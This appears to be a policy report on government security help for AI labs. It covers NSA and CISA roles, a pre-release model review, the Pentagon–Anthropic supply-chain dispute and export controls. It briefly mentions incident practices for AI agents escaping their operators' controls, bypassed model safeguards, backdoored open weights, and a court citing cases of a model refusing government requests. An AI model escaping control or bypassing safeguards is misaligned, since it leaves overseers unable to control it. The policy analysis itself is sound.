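CISA said it would fill the gap left by the ISAC's lost funding (Help Net Security, *CISA says it will fill the gap*), but it was shrinking too. It had about 3,732 funded posts in May 2025 (Federal News Network, *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions*, 2025) and about 2,200 employees by June 2026 (Daily Security Review, *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*, 2026). Funded posts include vacancies, so staff fell by less than these figures imply, about a third by most accounts. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) says that most of those who left were senior career officials, who are the hardest to replace.

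CISA's future size is unclear. The homeland security secretary told Congress in June that he was aiming for about 2,800 employees, which would require hiring. But the administration's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 full-time staff, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency could still grow if the cuts mostly removed vacant posts. In August the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) asked GAO to investigate and wrote that little was known about how the losses had affected CISA's services.

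The cuts seem to have had little to do with the quality of those services. A source familiar with President Trump's thinking told Axios that he associates CISA with its former director's claim that the 2020 election was very secure. An AI lab that relied on a government service would also face the risk of such cuts, even if the service were good.

Labs can prepare for this at modest cost. The Center for Internet Security was able to pay for the ISAC's services for almost seven months, which gave members some time to find money. A new centre for labs might have no other income, so it should build a reserve equal to a year's shared costs. With F at 300, that would take a single payment of 37.5 units from each of eight labs, whereas a lab that had to replace the service alone would pay 300 a year. Each lab should also keep a few people who can read its own logs, because a team that has handed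 over all its monitoring may need months to relearn the work.

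## What labs would owe the government in return

The agencies that would help a lab protect its model weights belong to the same government that buys its models, investigates its staff, restricts exports and spies on foreign countries. The information a lab shares for security, or its dependence on government help, could therefore affect its other dealings with the government.

### Five roles towards one lab

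The US government can deal with a lab in at least five ways at once:

| Role | Who plays it | What the government gains | How it could matter in another role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | NSA, CISA, DCSA | Network records, test reports, staff files | A regulator could cite a weakness that testers found |
| Customer | The Pentagon and civilian agencies | Contracts that it can cancel | Officials could make a contract depend on wider access to the model |
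| Investigator | The FBI and the Justice Department | Evidence from the lab's computers and staff | A customer could learn of failures that the lab had kept private |
| Regulator | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Power to stop sales and foreign access | A lab that fears new controls may agree to "voluntary" requests |
| Intelligence service | NSA | A model that it can use for spying | The agency may prefer that the lab keep certain abilities in the model |

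Information can pass between the government's security and regulatory roles even if nobody plans it. Suppose an NSA red team reaches a lab's dummy weights file in a week. The lab needs the team's report to fix its defences, but an export official who read it might conclude that the lab could not be trusted to store a powerful model.

Relying on the government for security would give it influence over a lab even if the lab shared no information. A lab that had replaced its own overnight security staff with a free government service would hesitate to refuse an unrelated government request, even if nobody threatened to withdraw the service.

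The NSA has the most obvious conflict because it defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. Newspapers reported in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken commercial encryption. NIST then advised against using a random number generator that the NSA had promoted as part of a federal standard, and later removed it from the standard. The NSA has not confirmed that it planted a weakness in the generator, but the episode made companies warier of its security advice.

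### The NSA's request for access

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

A lab could give the NSA access to a model in several ways. If the NSA sends questions to a model on the lab's servers, nobody makes a new copy of the weights, but the lab might see what the agency asks. If the NSA runs the model on its own computers, its questions stay secret from the lab, but foreign intelligence services could then try to steal the weights from the agency too.

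The NSA was already experimenting with versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency was testing defences on US military networks and assessing how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that receives a model for defensive testing can evidently use it for espionage too.

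Presidential memoranda from June direct defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The agencies are also to help willing companies protect their AI from foreign theft, according to *Under the Radar* from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Officials may therefore offer a lab protection and ask for its model at the same time.

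### The pre-release review

Executive Order 14409, which also led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, created a voluntary review of new models. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the design work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The review has four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold.
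2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the White House, CISA and others, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

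The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. It calls for "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and use, but states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A lab that wanted to rely on those terms would need them in a separate contract.

Outsiders cannot check whether the detailed terms are any stronger. The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the terms in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

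The review is legally voluntary, but labs have reasons to agree. Sources at leading companies told Axios in the spring that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that early cooperation can bring commercial advantages and that a company already in conflict with the government has little power to refuse.

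Some people close to the administration want to extend the review to internal models. The order covers only models that developers plan to release, and the America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 labs' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. The institute suggests widening the voluntary scheme, requiring labs to give the government access, or requiring regular reports on internal models. It makes a serious security argument that spies who stole a model the government had never seen would have better hacking tools than the people defending American networks. But wider access would also expose unreleased models, which labs guard most closely, to more people.

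The government is also asking labs for information about failures. On 16 October the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask labs to share incidents and near-misses with the NSA and the testing centre. These reports could help every lab, but they would also give the agency that wants the models a detailed record of how those models behave.

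### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The dispute over Claude, which began with a contract, is the clearest test of the relationship between labs and the government. The main primary document is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. DCSA gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, about twice as long as average clearance times suggest. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon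 was running it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want to use Claude for either purpose, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits.

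On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. The threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and signed the formal designation on 3 March. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude or began to phase it out.

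Some government use of Anthropic's models continued. The Pentagon relied on Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). April news reports cited in the order said the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, although NASA had earlier ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had used two laws:

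| | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law against sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |
| Main reason | Officials punished the company for public criticism, and the law requires a hostile motive | The law requires no hostile motive, and the Pentagon's fear that Claude might fail or refuse during operations was reasonable |

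The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the second law required a bad motive too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

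The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic therefore stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November a senior Pentagon official said the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

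None of the three actions that Judge Lin reviewed withdrew a security service or used information from one, so the case is weak evidence that the government would misuse a red team's report. It is stronger evidence that officials will use a security power in a commercial dispute, and that a clearance and years of praise from government customers give a company little protection.

### Export controls over a security flaw

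The government also acted as a regulator that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a less dangerous version of Mythos 5. According to the America First Policy Institute, officials had learned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

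The department eased the controls on 26 June and lifted those on Fable four days later. The concern was real, because the safeguards were meant to keep hacking tools from hostile states. But a lab that saw a newly found flaw lead to such an order might hesitate to show government testers the next flaw.

### Why a lab might accept anyway

Military suppliers accept similar conditions, including inspections and reporting their foreign owners, and do not choose how the armed forces use their products. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know before an operation whether the model will work. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models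 and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

The comparison with defence firms is imperfect, because labs have millions of private customers, some of whom would leave if they thought the NSA could read their data. A lab also knows more than the buyer about when its model is likely to fail.

Security help by itself does a lab little harm. Refusing it would not have protected Anthropic from the government's actions in February or June, because the government needed no information from a security service to take them. A lab should weigh the benefit of the help against the extra chance of a conflict with the government that joining creates. Suppose the free help is worth $60 million a year to the lab, like the security measure in the earlier invented example, and a conflict would cost it $2 billion. The lab should then accept unless joining raises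 the yearly chance of a conflict by more than three percentage points.

A lab that refuses government security help also puts everyone else at risk. If it cannot stop a foreign state by itself, that state may get the weights without accepting any limits on their use. Labs can accept a warning or a test of their defences without giving the government a model, so they have good reason to negotiate security help and model access separately.

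### Safeguards that would make help safer

**A separate operator.** Labs could send their data to a body with no intelligence or enforcement role, and that body would remove identifying details before agencies saw the data. There is a precedent in American aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers have since 1976 reported safety problems to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. France similarly keeps its network defence agency, ANSSI, apart from its foreign intelligence service.

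A separate operator also needs protection from political pressure, which the Commerce Department's testing centre may lack. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials say that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year. Closer ties to the White House would make it less independent, though some people think they could bring it more money and influence.

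A contract could state why an agency receives each kind of record, who may read it and when the agency must delete it. If an agency receives a model for testing, the contract could also bar it from using that model in its own operations. A lab cannot see what an agency does on a classified network, so the contract should give a cleared auditor outside the agency the job of checking compliance and telling the lab about any breach.

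A lab would want limits on how regulators could use the test reports, monitoring logs and staff interviews it shared with the agencies helping to secure it. Under NASA's aviation safety reporting system, aviation officials generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps victims of hacking, agreed in 2023 not to pass their confidential information to the data protection regulator without first seeking their consent. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also restricts regulators' use of what companies share, but only for threat indicators and defensive measures. The limits for labs would need exceptions for serious crimes and immediate danger, and officials who moved to another agency would still know about the weaknesses they had seen.

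A lab should have the right to end a service on reasonable notice, get its data back or have it deleted, and still receive warnings of an attack in progress. The Anthropic case shows why labs also need protection from retaliation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company. If the appeals ruling stands, a promise in a service contract might not prevent another exclusion. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that the Pentagon reached its decision first and found its reasons afterwards. Congress could reduce the risk of another exclusion by requiring notice and a hearing before officials exclude an American company, except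 in an emergency.

Labs would get better terms by negotiating together. RUSI warns that without a shared standard, each company bargains alone and governments can more easily shape what it offers. If six labs signed the same security agreement, officials could not easily offer one lab protection in exchange for a concession the others had refused. The labs would need antitrust advice before negotiating together.

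### Weight holders outside the arrangement

Small developers have the least bargaining power and often the weakest defences. The NSA offers its free services only to companies connected to defence work, and officials may overlook a start-up with no public model. The America First Policy Institute cites Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which has never released a model. A government that offered help only in exchange for a contract or early access would probably miss such companies. Basic monitoring and warnings should depend on how dangerous the weights are, regardless of what the company sells to the government.

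Developers who publish their weights need help for a shorter time, because nobody can steal a file that anyone may download. But a spy could take the file before release or secretly alter it so that every user downloads a backdoor. These developers therefore need secure storage before release and a digital signature that lets users check they have the right file. In August the White House told developers that the pre-release review would not cover open-weight models, according to Defense One. The review would therefore leave out models whose release cannot be reversed.

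RUSI argues that the June controls showed allies how quickly Washington could cut off a frontier model, and that such episodes encourage countries to build their own models or use open Chinese ones. Each new national model would add weight holders that the American security services don't protect.

When an American lab keeps copies of its weights abroad, the host country controls the site and can send police into it, while American agencies would need that country's permission to test the building's security or question local staff. A data centre in a country that spies on the United States would be a poor place to store weights, however well the lab guarded its own servers.

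### What Britain, the European Union and allies offer

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security help | Free NSA services for defence contractors, and warnings from several agencies | Free NCSC warnings and advice for British organisations | No common service for labs, though national agencies such as ANSSI help companies in their own countries |
| Government testing of models | Voluntary, by the NSA and the Commerce Department | Voluntary, by the AI Security Institute | The AI Office can demand access |
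| Duty to protect weights | No general federal duty | No specific duty | Developers of the most capable models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure |

Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so labs can cooperate with it more easily. The Associated Press put its budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart, which lets it offer more expert staff. However, it mainly tests what models can do, and the NCSC is responsible for defending companies' networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, so British labs face the same conflict between an agency's roles as protector and spy.

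The EU relies on legal duties instead. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate models and appoint outside experts. The legal basis for these powers is published, whereas the American threshold is classified. Fines for developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the rules also apply to American labs that sell their models in the EU. RUSI reports that labs are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The EU also has no intelligence service of its own that could warn labs of spies, since national security remains a matter for its member states.

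Allies could fill some of the gaps without building a new organisation. The NSA and GCHQ have shared intelligence since the 1940s, so an American tearline about a hacking group could reach a British lab through the NCSC. A lab could limit overseas copies of its weights to countries whose security agency had agreed to inspect the site, vet its key staff and report any attack to both governments. Allied governments already vouch for one another's cleared defence contractors in a similar way. The agreement should also settle what happens if Washington orders the lab to cut off foreigners, because local technicians might lose access to the systems they protect.
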